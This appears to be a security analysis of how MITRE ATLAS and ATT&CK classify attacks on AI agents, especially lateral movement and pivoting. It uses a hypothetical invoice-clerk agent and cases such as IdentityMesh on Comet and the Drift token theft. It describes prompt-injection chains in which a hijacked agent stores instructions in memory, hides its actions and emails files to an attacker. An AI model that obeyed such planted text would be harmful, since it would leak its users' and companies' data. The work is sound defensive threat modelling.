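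ATLAS had few techniques specific to agents until autumn 2025, when MITRE added a set developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques. Four are ways to persist by altering the agent's context in general, its memory, a running conversation, or the configuration files that several agents may share. Another four, under Discovery, are ways to learn which data the agent can read, which tools it has and which events trigger it. Brodt and colleagues call this reconnaissance. The remaining six cover collecting data through the agent, finding passwords and keys in its documents or settings, and sending data out with its tools.

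MITRE added more techniques in late November 2025. In one, the attacker has the agent search connected services, such as a document store or a chat system, for passwords. In another, the attacker uses the agent's tools to destroy data. A third covers web pages designed to bait an agent into clicking a button or copying malicious code.

The next large addition to ATLAS came from an investigation of OpenClaw, the agent that the attackers in the Cline case installed on thousands of computers. MITRE (2026) published the investigation on 9 February 2026. Sundar (2026) explains in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that MITRE's team matched the attackers' behaviour in OpenClaw incidents to ATLAS techniques and mapped the order of the steps. The team then looked for "chokepoint" techniques, on which attackers rely. The work produced four case studies and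 seven new techniques. In one case, a single injected prompt turned the agent into what MITRE calls a "persistent, automated command & control implant".

A real chokepoint would be valuable to defenders because many stages of the promptware chain are optional. But four cases involving one product are limited evidence of what attackers cannot avoid. OpenClaw can act across a user's systems without continuous supervision, so an attacker might need a different route into a more restricted agent.

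The implant case corresponds to MITRE's AI Agent technique, which is listed under Command and Control. The attacker uses prompt injection to get the agent to fetch commands and carry them out with its own tools. Changing the agent's memory or configuration can make this control last, and the attacker may also tell the agent not to report its actions. Rehberger's ChatGPT demonstration fits this description closely.

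ATLAS has three more techniques under Command and Control, none of which requires a compromised agent. One is the reverse shell, a long-established method in which the victim's machine opens a connection to the attacker. In the other two, malware hides its messages in traffic to an AI service, through either the service's API or its website. MITRE's example of the API technique is SesameOp, a backdoor that Microsoft reported in November 2025, which received its commands through an OpenAI API. The AI service only relays the messages in such an attack. A defender who finds unusual traffic to an AI provider therefore has to determine whether the attacker is controlling a program or an agent, because the remedy differs.

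In March 2026, MITRE added AI Agent Tool Poisoning, and in July it split the technique into three. An attacker may poison a tool's description, which the model reads when deciding what to call. This can work even if the agent never uses the poisoned tool, because the context window may contain the descriptions of all connected tools. The attacker may instead poison the tool's code, so that an email tool sends the requested message but also secretly sends a copy to a stranger. The attacker may also make the tool return instructions along with its results. MITRE separates all three from cases where an uncompromised tool fetches a document that someone else has poisoned, as when the clerk's agent reads a false invoice.

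Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a MITRE project with 16 member companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, helped develop, update and expand ATLAS through more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. They also report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. Defenders get new entries sooner, but a description of ATLAS can be out of date within weeks.

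The table applies the July 2026 techniques to an attack on the clerk's agent.

| Event | ATLAS technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker emails an invoice containing instructions | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Initial Access, Persistence |
| The agent reads the invoice and follows the instructions | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Execution |
| The agent checks which tools it has | Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions | Discovery |
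| The agent saves the instructions to its memory | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Persistence |
| The agent fetches further orders from a web page | AI Agent | Command and Control |
| The agent opens the file server | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Execution, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement |
| The agent gathers the contracts | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | Collection |
| The agent emails them to the attacker | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Exfiltration |

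In the first two rows, MITRE separates the arrival of the injected text from the moment the model acts on it, whereas Brodt and colleagues treat injection as initial access in their promptware chain. NVIDIA makes the same distinction as MITRE, calling the two stages poisoning and hijacking.

MITRE partly agrees with Brodt and colleagues about jailbreaking, which it lists under both Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion. MITRE defines Privilege Escalation as gaining higher-level permissions, such as an administrator's, so the objection that a jailbreak leaves the agent's access tokens unchanged applies to MITRE's classification too. They disagree more clearly about delayed tool invocation, which Brodt and colleagues count as privilege escalation, while MITRE lists instructions that wait for a later event only under Defense Evasion.

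### The techniques under Lateral Movement

MITRE's definition of Lateral Movement begins, "The adversary is trying to move through your AI environment." It then lists places an attacker may head for, mostly systems for building and running models, including model registries, training pipelines, and the databases that hold searchable documents for retrieval. MITRE also treats agents as destinations, noting that they may be valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

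The tactic contains three techniques and four sub-techniques.

| Entry | What the attacker does | Part played by the victim's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Sends deceptive messages to gain access | None |
| Phishing: Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM | Has a language model talk a chosen person into revealing information | None required |
| Phishing: Deepfake-Assisted Phishing | Imitates a trusted person's voice or face | None |
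| AI Agent Tool Invocation | Uses an agent's tools to reach connected applications and data | Means of movement |
| Use Alternate Authentication Material | Gets in with stolen material other than a password | Possible destination |
| Use Alternate Authentication Material: Application Access Token | Uses a stolen token to reach a restricted service | Possible destination |
| Use Alternate Authentication Material: Web Session Cookie | Uses a cookie stolen from a signed-in user's browser | Possible destination, through its control panel |

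ATLAS therefore covers movement both towards AI systems and through agents, but only AI Agent Tool Invocation specifically describes movement through an agent. That technique is older than the tactic. MITRE created it in October 2023 as LLM Plugin Compromise and renamed it in autumn 2025.

The entries for stolen tokens and cookies describe a different event from the misuse of an agent's delegated authority. A thief who copies a token uses it from another machine, and the file server may record an unfamiliar address. When a compromised agent opens the file server, the request comes from the usual machine, so a check on where requests come from might catch the thief but would miss the agent.

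AI Agent Tool Invocation can fall under several tactics. If the clerk's agent searches the mailbox it normally uses, an analyst would probably call this Execution, but if it opens the file server, it is Lateral Movement. It may also be Privilege Escalation, since some agents have tools that their users cannot reach directly. The technique's name does not distinguish these cases, so the analyst also has to record which service the agent reached and with whose permission.

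In July 2026, MITRE extended the technique to applications that an agent opens indirectly, for example through a special link that starts a program on the user's device. Opening an application this way may avoid the usual request for confirmation. The revised wording covers the attack in which a calendar entry led Google's assistant to open Zoom. Brodt and colleagues also counted this attack as lateral movement.

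### Communication between agents

The July 2026 release has no technique for an agent that passes an attacker's instructions to another agent. The closest is LLM Prompt Self-Replication, which MITRE added in March 2025. In this technique, an injected prompt makes a model copy the prompt into its output, which can then carry it to other models. In another technique, Thread, the attacker poisons a conversation that several people share. If an agent is in a company chat channel, one malicious message can affect how the agent later treats everyone in the channel. An attacker who changes a configuration file can also affect every agent that uses it.

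MITRE lists all three under Persistence. They keep the attacker's instructions in place, but an analyst who looks only in the Lateral Movement column for ways an attack spreads between agents will miss them. He and colleagues exploited the handover of a task from a main agent to a second one. That handover would probably have to go under AI Agent Tool Invocation, but MITRE does not mention a second agent, or instructions that gain authority as they pass between agents, in its description of that technique.

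MITRE's entry for AI Service API, a technique added in the first update of 2026, covers SesameOp and concerns messages between an attacker and a compromised system. The technique therefore does not fill this gap, though it can sound as if it does when Zenity, which contributed to the update, introduces it by describing how closely agents depend on service interfaces and on the software that coordinates them.

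### Feasible, demonstrated and realized

Since September 2025, MITRE has given each ATLAS technique a maturity label that shows how strong the evidence for it is:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has been effective in a test attack or demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident against such a system.

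MITRE bases ATT&CK largely on reports of real intrusions, but it admits techniques with weaker evidence to ATLAS and labels them. This lets defenders prepare for an attack before criminals use it. Since the spring 2026 updates, defenders can also filter the matrix by label. Without the filter, a technique from a laboratory looks as established as one from a criminal case.

MITRE labels seven of the eight techniques in the table for the clerk's agent as demonstrated and only one, exfiltration through the agent's tools, as realized. The seven include AI Agent Tool Invocation, the main entry for movement through an agent, and the technique that matches the OpenClaw implant. The label on the latter suggests that MITRE regards the OpenClaw case as a demonstration, although it writes of OpenClaw "incidents". Nearly all of the 36 promptware cases were also demonstrations.

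A realized label does not always mean that an attacker hijacked a model, either. AI Agent Tool Poisoning is labeled realized, but of its three sub-techniques only poisoned code is, while poisoned descriptions are labeled demonstrated and poisoned responses feasible. For poisoned code, MITRE cites a malicious MCP email tool that stole users' messages, and notes that such code works without the model following any malicious instruction. A defender may therefore learn more about malicious software than about prompt injection from the real incidents behind the general label. Deploy AI Agent, also realized, covers agents that the attacker launches inside the victim's network, so the victim need not have had an agent to compromise.

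MITRE's labels aren't entirely consistent. It labels data destruction through an agent's tools as realized, but tool invocation, which that technique requires, as only demonstrated. It labels deepfake-assisted phishing as feasible while citing reports of real frauds, including one that allegedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. It labels indirect prompt injection as demonstrated, although the attack on Cline that Krebs on Security reported seems to qualify as a real case. It is safer to read a label as the least that MITRE has confirmed. Even a realized label requires only one incident, so it doesn't show how often attackers use the technique.

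### AI in ATT&CK's 2026 releases

ATT&CK changed less than ATLAS with respect to AI. MITRE's summary of the main changes in version 19, released on 28 April 2026, lists no AI techniques. The largest change split Defense Evasion into Stealth, for avoiding notice, and Defense Impairment, for weakening defences. ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic in July, so anyone comparing the two matrices has to divide its techniques by hand. Hiding a prompt in invisible text seems to belong under Stealth, while changing an agent's settings so that it no longer asks for approval looks more like Defense Impairment.

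MITRE added "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" to ATT&CK's matrix for company networks in version 20, released on 13 October 2026. Its summary of the release does not include their names or tactics. "AI-enabled" presumably refers to attackers who use AI, as in the AI-assisted campaign added in the same release. "AI-focused" could include attacks on a company's own agents, but the phrase alone does not establish this. The additions are probably few, because the matrix gained a net five techniques and four sub-techniques between April and October, and not all of them concern AI.

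The links between the matrices better indicate how ATT&CK treated compromised agents before October. MITRE records when an ATLAS technique has a counterpart in ATT&CK. Phishing has one, and so do the entries for stolen tokens and cookies. None of the eight techniques in the table for the clerk's agent, including AI Agent Tool Invocation, had a counterpart in July 2026. A security team that uses only ATT&CK's categories in its alerts and reports could record that someone used a valid account to open the file server. It would need ATLAS or its own label to record that the company's agent did so on an attacker's instructions.

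## What lateral movement and pivoting mean for an agent

A security team has to decide whether the clerk's agent moved laterally to the file server before it can label what the agent did there. The agent reached the server with a token the company had issued for that purpose, and none of the attacker's programs ran on the server. Definitions of lateral movement differ on whether this counts, so the choice of definition affects how often AI agents appear to do it.

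### Three definitions

In ATT&CK, MITRE defines lateral movement as the techniques attackers use to "enter and control remote systems on a network". Attackers often have to explore the network to find their target, then pass through several systems and accounts to reach it. They may install their own remote access tools, or use legitimate passwords and the tools already there, which can be harder to notice.

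It is unclear how much control lateral movement requires. MITRE lists the use of a stolen token under the tactic even if the attacker only uses it to access information. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* (2018), the equivalent entry for mobile devices, states that an attacker may just gather information from the remote system without running any tools on it. It is also unclear whether a second agent on the same machine is a "remote system". MITRE avoids that problem in ATLAS by writing "other systems or components".

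Pivoting has a narrower meaning in network security. *Pivot Attack Classification for Cyber Threat Intelligence* describes a tunnel that carries the attacker's commands in and the results back out. Attackers need this tunnel when a firewall keeps the inner parts of a network off the internet. *The Unified Kill Chain* likewise limits pivoting to systems that are "not directly accessible".

An attacker can pivot without moving laterally, for example by scanning a server through the clerk's computer but never getting into the server. An attacker can also move laterally without pivoting, using a virus that copies itself to a shared drive and infects the computer of anyone who opens it, which requires no tunnel.

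The narrow meaning of pivoting fits AI agents poorly. An agent reads a request and then writes its own tool calls, rather than forwarding the attacker's traffic. The attacker also usually needs permission from the agent, not a route. Anyone can connect to an online mail service, for example, but the agent has permission to use it. *AI agents as attack pivots* (Schneider, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to mean an attacker's use of an agent's own connections to get from one system to another.

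The promptware paper has the broadest definition of lateral movement. Brodt and colleagues include any spread from the first point of compromise to further agents, users, applications or systems, and sort it by the boundary the attack crosses:

- Between agents in one application: one agent contaminates the orchestrator's context window, which sets another agent to work.
- Between applications on one device: the agent uses permissions from the operating system to start another program.
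- Between users of the same application: an injected prompt makes an email assistant copy the prompt into outgoing messages, which other people's assistants then read.
- Between applications on different devices: one application stores or publishes poisoned data that another application's language model later reads.

The last two matter most for the scale of an attack, because they let one successful injection compromise many systems. In the second, the agent counts as moving laterally when it starts a program it was always allowed to start, even if the attacker gains no lasting foothold anywhere.

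### Neighbouring terms

Privilege escalation concerns what an attacker can do, while lateral movement concerns where they can do it. *Credential Access (TA0006)*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reproduces MITRE's definition of escalation, with examples ranging from full control of a machine to an ordinary account that can perform a specific function. An attacker who goes from the clerk's agent to a colleague's agent with the same permissions has moved laterally without escalating. If the attacker instead gets the clerk's agent to change its own settings so that it can approve payments, the attacker has escalated privileges while staying in the same agent.

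Collection can look like lateral movement when an agent visits several services to gather data. MITRE's *Data from Information Repositories* treats excessive reading of shared drives, SharePoint or Slack as collection, even when it involves access tokens. Exfiltration crosses a boundary, but the attacker already controls the destination and so gains no new system.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1677 Poisoned Pipeline Execution* covers attacks on the automated systems that build and release software. It separates lateral movement to more machines from supply chain compromise, in which the attacker slips malicious components into the software being released. Brodt and colleagues don't make this distinction. In one of their cases, researchers got the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to add a backdoor to a software project, and the entry under lateral movement is "supply chain". Anyone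 who installs that software is a new victim, for whom the backdoor is initial access.

OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, includes cascading failure in its list of risks for AI agents. Schneider cites it as describing the same spread across systems that he calls lateral movement. But failures can cascade without an attacker. If the clerk's agent reads a price in yen as a price in dollars, the agents that schedule payments and forecast cash will both go wrong, though nobody has gained control of either. An attack and an accident can look alike at first, so an investigator has to find out whether the later agents were following an attacker's instructions or only working from bad data.

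### Four test cases

In each of these hypothetical cases, a prompt injection has already compromised the first agent.

| What the agent does | ATT&CK's lateral movement | Pivoting in the network sense | Brodt and colleagues' lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the mailbox its user connected | No, this is collection | Only if outsiders cannot connect to the mail server and the agent sends the contents back | No, if the injection came by email |
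| Opens a smart-home window | Doubtful | Doubtful, because a command goes through but little comes back | Yes, if it sets another agent or application to work |
| Writes a poisoned note that another agent later reads | Yes, once the second agent obeys and if it is a separate system | No, because nothing relays commands | Yes |
| Asks a more privileged agent to act | Yes, if the second agent is a separate system, and also privilege escalation | Only if outsiders cannot reach the second agent and its answer gets back to the attacker | Yes |

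The mailbox is the clearest case of access that isn't lateral movement. The user connected it, the agent reads it every day, and the attacker's reach has not grown since the injection. Brodt and colleagues seem to agree, because they record no lateral movement for EchoLeak, an attack in which a malicious email made Microsoft's assistant leak data. But they do record movement between applications for an attack in which a poisoned GitHub issue led an AI browser to take data from the user's Gmail. Reading a mailbox can therefore count as lateral movement or not, depending on where the injection came in.

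The answer also changes if the agent does more than read. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* describes how a thief with a token for someone's email can get into that person's accounts on other services by requesting password resets. A compromised agent that did this would gain access nobody had given it, which is lateral movement under any of the broader definitions.

The smart-home window is harder to classify. Brodt and colleagues discuss opening windows under actions on objective, as physical harm. But their table lists "permission abuse" as the lateral movement in the attack on Google's assistant, in a row that covers both the smart-home devices and the Zoom video, and they explain that entry only for Zoom. Unless the window is opened to let a burglar in, it makes more sense to treat the open window as the objective, because the attacker can't go anywhere else from a controller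 that accepts only "open" and "close". One could still argue that opening it counts as lateral movement under ATT&CK, since the attacker controls a remote system.

When the first agent writes the poisoned note, the attacker has only prepared a move. The second agent may never read the note, or may ignore its instructions. If it obeys, the attacker can use a second set of tools and permissions. This is lateral movement in the ordinary sense, even though the two agents were never connected. Two agents that share one server and one account are a weaker case under ATT&CK, because the attacker has not reached a new system.

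An agent that asks a more privileged agent to act for it combines lateral movement with privilege escalation. Suppose the clerk's agent can't approve payments but can send requests to an agent that can. The second agent has the "specific function" that CISA lists among its examples of elevated access. Brodt and colleagues would call this lateral movement only, because they reserve privilege escalation for jailbreaking. The handovers that He and colleagues tested would also count as movement between agents, although the attack didn't require the second agent to have wider permissions.

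### What the broad definition does to the numbers

Of the 11 promptware cases with lateral movement, four have only "permission abuse" in that column. If those four are not counted as lateral movement, seven remain, and the share of cases with lateral movement falls from 25 to 17 per cent for 2024 and from 38 to 24 per cent for 2025–26. The supply chain case is also doubtful, and without it the 2025–26 share would fall to 19 per cent.

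Brodt and colleagues also apply the lateral movement label unevenly. In two of their cases, a web page gets Anthropic's Claude to run an attacker's code while it is operating a computer. The case from October 2024 has no lateral movement entry, while the one from December 2025 lists permission abuse there. Almost every successful attack on an agent abuses its permissions, so applying the label consistently could either raise the count a lot or lower it. Part of the apparent rise in lateral movement may therefore come from how they labelled the cases.

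Permission abuse still matters, since an agent can do great damage with the access it already has, but it calls for a different response than lateral movement. A company that finds lateral movement has to search its other agents and accounts for signs of the attacker. If the agent only misused its own access, the company can limit the search to the services connected to that agent.

### The nearest techniques in ATT&CK

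ATT&CK already describes moves that resemble an agent's. The table pairs them, following the descriptions MITRE gives under Lateral Movement.

| What the compromised agent does | Nearest ATT&CK technique | Where the likeness holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a connected service with its token | Application Access Token (T1550.001) | The token opens the service without a password | ATT&CK's attacker steals the token, while the agent rightfully holds it |
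| Acts in a service as its user | Remote Services (T1021) | The service sees a valid account and allows whatever the user may do | ATT&CK's attacker logs in, while the agent already has access |
| Sends a deceptive request from inside the company | Internal Spearphishing (T1534) | The recipient trusts a familiar sender | ATT&CK's victim is a person, who may hesitate or ask a colleague |
| Leaves a poisoned note in a shared store | Taint Shared Content (T1080) | The content waits for someone else to open it | ATT&CK's attacker adds harmful code, while the note is only text |
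| Gives orders to many agents as their orchestrator | Software Deployment Tools (T1072) | One system has standing authority over many others | A deployment tool's targets run exact commands, while agents interpret a request and may refuse |

One way to judge these likenesses is to check whether the old countermeasures still work. For stolen tokens, MITRE recommends tying each token to a secret or a device, so that a copy won't work elsewhere, and limiting which networks it can be used from. Neither measure stops a compromised agent, which uses its own token from the usual place. Other parts of MITRE's entry on stolen tokens apply well to agents. It advises companies to check that each account's permissions are appropriate, and warns that abuse through a programming interface is hard to detect because it can look like a legitimate workflow.

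MITRE's *Remote Services* (2017) recommends a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. That helps when an intruder signs in with a stolen password, but an agent with a valid token usually doesn't have to sign in again. The entry also recommends limiting which services an account may use, which works as well for an agent as for a person.

How closely a compromised agent's message resembles internal spearphishing depends on who receives it. MITRE's *Internal Spearphishing* (2019) covers attackers who take over an employee's account and use it to deceive colleagues, by email or in chat applications such as Microsoft Teams. A message sent from the clerk's account to the clerk's colleagues fits this entry almost exactly, and Brodt and colleagues point out that the agent could also copy the clerk's writing style. The match is much looser if the recipient is another agent. There may be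 no attachment or link for a monitoring system to notice, and the receiving agent may act on the request within seconds. MITRE notes that preventive controls do little against internal spearphishing because it abuses ordinary features, and this applies to agents too.

MITRE's *Taint Shared Content* (2017) recommends antivirus software and blocking unknown programs, which don't stop a note in plain English. It also recommends limiting who can write to shared folders, which would work against the clerk's agent unless its job includes updating the supplier file.

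Deployment tools install and update programs across a whole company. According to MITRE's *Software Deployment Tools* (2017), an attacker who gets into one may be able to run code on every connected machine, and one group used an antivirus product's management console to distribute malware as a routine task. MITRE recommends that only a few administrators have access. A company can also limit who configures an orchestrator, but it's harder to limit who influences it, because the orchestrator reads what its agents send back, and any of them may have just read a document from an outsider, such as an invoice.

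### Whether agents have brought a new kind of movement

Schneider, a consultant who sells security assessments of AI agents, argues that attacks through agents are a third class of lateral movement. The first two are movement through the network, in which an intruder goes from machine to machine, and movement through identities, in which the intruder steals passwords or tokens and uses them on other services. His argument rests on four premises: the attacker exploits no software flaw, steals no credential, opens no new network path, and gives instructions in ordinary language.

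Lateral movement without an exploit is not new. An intruder can sign in with a valid account, as in MITRE's entry on remote services, or deceive a colleague of the compromised user by email.

Attackers have also moved laterally without stealing a credential. MITRE's *Remote Service Session Hijacking* (2020) covers intruders who take over a connection a user has already opened. MITRE notes that on Windows, an intruder with the highest permissions on a machine can do this without a password and without alerting the user. The precedent is imperfect because this intruder already controls the machine, while the sender of a poisoned invoice has no such control.

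A closer match is the FTP bounce, an old attack on file transfer servers. The protocol had a command that told the server which address to connect to, and an attacker could give it the address of a third machine. The server then made a connection that the attacker's computer could not have made. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a program that misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority, and Schneider applies the same term to agents. Nearly all modern FTP servers refuse to connect to any machine except the one that sent the command. An agent can't follow such a simple rule because it needs to connect to other services to do its tasks.

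The use of existing paths also has precedents. MITRE describes a form of session hijacking in which an intruder uses a trusted connection already running from one machine to another. Its *Trusted Relationship* technique covers attackers who enter through a supplier's or contractor's access, which may receive less scrutiny than other routes. This is a technique for entering a network rather than moving through it, but it also relies on a connection that somebody set up for legitimate reasons.

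The most substantial premise is that language carries the attack. Internal spearphishing also works through language, but on people. Text from strangers can also misdirect a machine. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes attacks in which the name of a branch in a software project affects a build system that trusts the name. Such text has to exploit how a particular program handles its input. An attack on an agent can use ordinary sentences, as phishing does, and can work without deceiving any person.

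Each feature has a precedent, but none of these older techniques has all four. Schneider similarly claims that no technology before agents combined broad access to tools, freedom to act without approval, and instructions in natural language. The claim is plausible, but it supports calling agent pivoting a new technique more clearly than calling it a new class of movement.

Schneider anticipates the objection that an agent's movement is just movement through identities, since the agent signs in to everything with tokens. He answers that the attacker never touches the tokens and instead influences the agent's decisions about how to use them. He is right that this is a third class of movement if the classes are defined by what the attacker has to acquire, because influence over a decision is different from a route or an identity. But ATT&CK and ATLAS group techniques by the attacker's goal,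 which is still to reach further systems.

Schneider also cites six frameworks and research projects that have recognised the pattern. They show that many specialists take the problem seriously, but not that it belongs to a new class. MITRE, one of the six, filed movement through an agent's tools in ATLAS under a tactic with the old name and much the same definition. His only confirmed incident, the attack on Cline, is also a mixed example, because the attacker published the rogue software with a stolen token, and countermeasures against stolen credentials could still have worked at that step.

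## Pivoting from an agent to the services it is connected to

The clerk's agent has a token for each service it uses. The mailbox and the file server may have no connection with each other, and the people who run them may never have wanted one. The agent creates a connection once it can read from one service and act in the other. An attacker can use that connection in six steps:

1. The clerk connects the agent to the mailbox and the file server. Each service issues a token, which the software around the model stores.
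2. An outsider emails the company an invoice that contains instructions.
3. The clerk asks the agent to process the day's invoices. The agent opens the message with the mailbox token, and the text enters the context window.
4. The model follows the instructions and calls the tool that opens files. The software adds the file server's token to the call.
5. The file server finds the token valid and returns a contract, which also enters the context window.
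6. The model calls the email tool and sends the contract to the attacker.

Every check in this sequence works as designed. Each service confirms that the token permits the request, but has no information about the text that led to the request. The attacker never learns either token, and the model usually doesn't need to see them, since the software can add the token after the model chooses the tool.

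The hostile text can come from less obvious places than an email, such as the labels that administrators attach to cloud servers. In a demonstration Schneider describes, an agent working with Prowler, a program that checks cloud accounts for security problems, read hostile text in these labels and called tools outside its intended task. Anyone can submit text through a public contact form or email address, but an attacker would normally need some access to the cloud account to write a label, so this route suits an intruder who already has a foothold.

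### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy", for a program misled in this way, comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler on a machine that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a protected system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Customers could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer entered the name of the billing records file, which was in the protected directory. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

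The clerk's agent corresponds to the compiler, the invoice to the file name, and the contracts to the billing records. In both cases, someone who lacks a permission acts through a program that has it, and the system checks only the program's permission. Schneider calls the agent's standing permissions "ambient authority", meaning that they apply to whatever the agent does, without anyone granting them for a particular action.

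Hardy's remedy was the capability, which combines the name of a file with permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could give it one for the billing records only if the customer already had one. If the agent worked this way, the sender of an invoice would have no capability for the contracts, so a request that originated in the invoice would fail.

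Tracing a request to its origin is difficult. Hardy's compiler received the file name as a separate item, but an agent's context window mixes the clerk's request with the invoice, and nothing in a tool call identifies the passage that caused it. Developers who want to apply Hardy's remedy have to use the software around the model to track where text came from.

### What an MCP server adds

An MCP server is a program that gives an agent a list of tools and passes the agent's calls to a service. One agent can use many MCP servers, and several agents can share the same one.

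Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg, who work for the AI security vendor Lasso, explain the assumption behind this arrangement in *IdentityMesh* (2025). The services appear to be separate because each tool call has permission for a particular service, and each service checks its own key or token. But these checks don't stop an agent from using what it read in one service to decide what to do in another. The MCP servers for the mailbox and the file server may each have a complete log of their own calls, but neither log would show that an email led the agent to open a contract.

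An MCP server can also be a target itself, because it may hold credentials for the service behind it. Schneider cites a flaw in mcp-atlassian, a server that connects agents to the workplace programs Jira and Confluence. An attacker without an account could use the flaw to steal the cloud credentials that the server's tools used. This attack needs no prompt injection, and a review of the tools' descriptions would not reveal it. Google Cloud advises security teams to treat MCP servers as untrusted components, since an update can add malicious code to a previously harmless connection.

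### Stealing the tokens or hijacking the agent

An attacker can use an agent's connections by stealing its tokens or hijacking the agent. The largest known theft of this kind involved Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Companies had connected Drift to other services, especially Salesforce, where they kept customer and sales records.

Between 8 and 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report for Google and its security consultancy, Mandiant. The attacker also had tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than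 700 potentially affected organisations. The attacker used the tokens directly, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone gave the chat agent instructions. Drift mattered to the attack only because so many companies had given it access.

The Salesforce logs recorded the attacker as a legitimate user, the Drift connection, but other details were out of place. Some requests came through Tor, which hides a user's address, and others from rented cloud servers. One of the programs identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". The attacker later deleted the export jobs, but the logs survived, so customers could still investigate which data the attacker had taken.

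A hijacked agent leaves none of those signs, because its requests come from the usual account, address and software. Zeki Turedi of the security company CrowdStrike says in ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks 'much more dangerous'* that it is difficult even to tell a person from an agent acting on that person's behalf. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey cited in the same article, 68 per cent of respondents could not accurately distinguish the two.

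The order of the agent's actions may still reveal the attack. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends that developers supply a record of tool calls so that a security team can look for illogical sequences, such as a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service. Schneider would also record the source of each input and how far the company trusts it. He writes that a hijacked agent's behaviour looks identical to normal behaviour, but also that a sudden request for data the agent has never used should raise an alert. That alert could catch an attacker who sends the clerk's agent to the personnel files, but it would miss one who wants the contracts, which the agent opens every day.

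Revoking a token disables every copy of it. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, after the attacker had been exporting data for at least ten days. The attacker had also searched the exported records for other secrets, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud services. These secrets kept working until each customer found and replaced them.

Revoking credentials by hand may also be too slow. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an intrusion in which an attacker's own AI agent searched public code for secrets. Within five minutes, it had found one, signed in to a company's Microsoft cloud account and started taking data.

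If an attacker has hijacked the agent rather than stolen a copy of its token, revoking the file server token prevents the agent from opening more contracts but also stops its legitimate work. If the company then issues a new token while the poisoned invoice is still in the mailbox or the instructions are still in the agent's memory, the agent may repeat the attack. The company therefore has to find and remove the hostile text before it reconnects the agent.

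Network segmentation, which divides a company's network into zones and restricts traffic between them, does little against either method. The Drift thief connected to Salesforce over the internet, so the traffic never passed through the victims' networks. A Salesforce rule that accepted the token only from Drift's usual addresses could have blocked the thief, but such a rule restricts where the token can be used and doesn't segment the network. A hijacked agent's traffic may cross the company's network, but the company has to allow it because the agent needs both connections for its job.

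Attackers who use stolen tokens do not always send data to a suspicious destination. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports on attackers who used stolen tokens to plant small automated jobs in companies' private repositories. The jobs printed secrets to a log, which the attackers downloaded through GitHub's ordinary interface. Defenders had no outside domain to block, although GitHub's audit logs recorded the name of the attackers' tool.

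### Living off the agent

Security teams say that attackers "live off the land" when they use a victim's legitimate software instead of malware. A common example is PowerShell, Microsoft's tool for running administrative commands. The equivalent with an AI agent is "living off the agent", although CrowdStrike's phrase is "living off the AI land". Turedi considers agents more dangerous than PowerShell because they can reach more of a company's systems. An agent's reach depends on the tokens the company has issued.

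CrowdStrike has observed attackers misusing legitimate AI tools at dozens of organisations to generate malicious commands and steal data. ITPro's report on this does not distinguish between agents that attackers hijacked through hostile text and tools that intruders used after breaking in by other means, so the figure does not show how often attackers pivot in the way described above.

Hijacking an agent can also lead to the theft of credentials. In one of Mandiant's tests, a flaw in a tool that a chatbot could call let testers recover the key the agent used to query service tickets. Mandiant's *AI Risk and Resilience Report 2026* (2026) describes a real intrusion at a software company, where an attacker took over a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned. The package installed a program that stole GitHub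 tokens, and a worm then spread through about 100 of the company's internal code repositories. A company that finds a hijacked agent should therefore check whether the attacker also stole a token, because the attacker could keep using it after the agent is shut down.

Some agents make theft easier by leaving secrets in files. When a developer allows the coding agent Claude Code to run a command without asking again, the agent saves the whole command to a settings file, including any password in it. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files, from 1,994 of the roughly 103,600 projects that had one, or about 2 per cent. Anyone who finds one of these secrets can use it without hijacking the agent.

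### IdentityMesh: from a GitHub issue to Gmail

Lanyado and colleagues demonstrated the pivot on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. A browser normally keeps websites apart, so code on a GitHub page can't read the Gmail page in the next tab. Comet's agent can work on both pages because it uses the sites the user is signed in to.

The attacker filed a GitHub issue, a bug report that outsiders can post, and presented instructions in it as steps for fixing the bug. When a developer used Comet to review the issue, the agent opened Gmail, read the latest email and posted its contents as a public comment on the issue. It then marked the issue as resolved.

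The attack came in through GitHub and the data left through it, so the attacker needed no server to receive the data. The agent performed every action through the developer's own accounts. Lanyado and colleagues add that Comet's agent didn't ask the user to approve each step by default. They don't report how many attempts they made, so the demonstration shows that the pivot was possible in July 2025 but not how reliably it worked.

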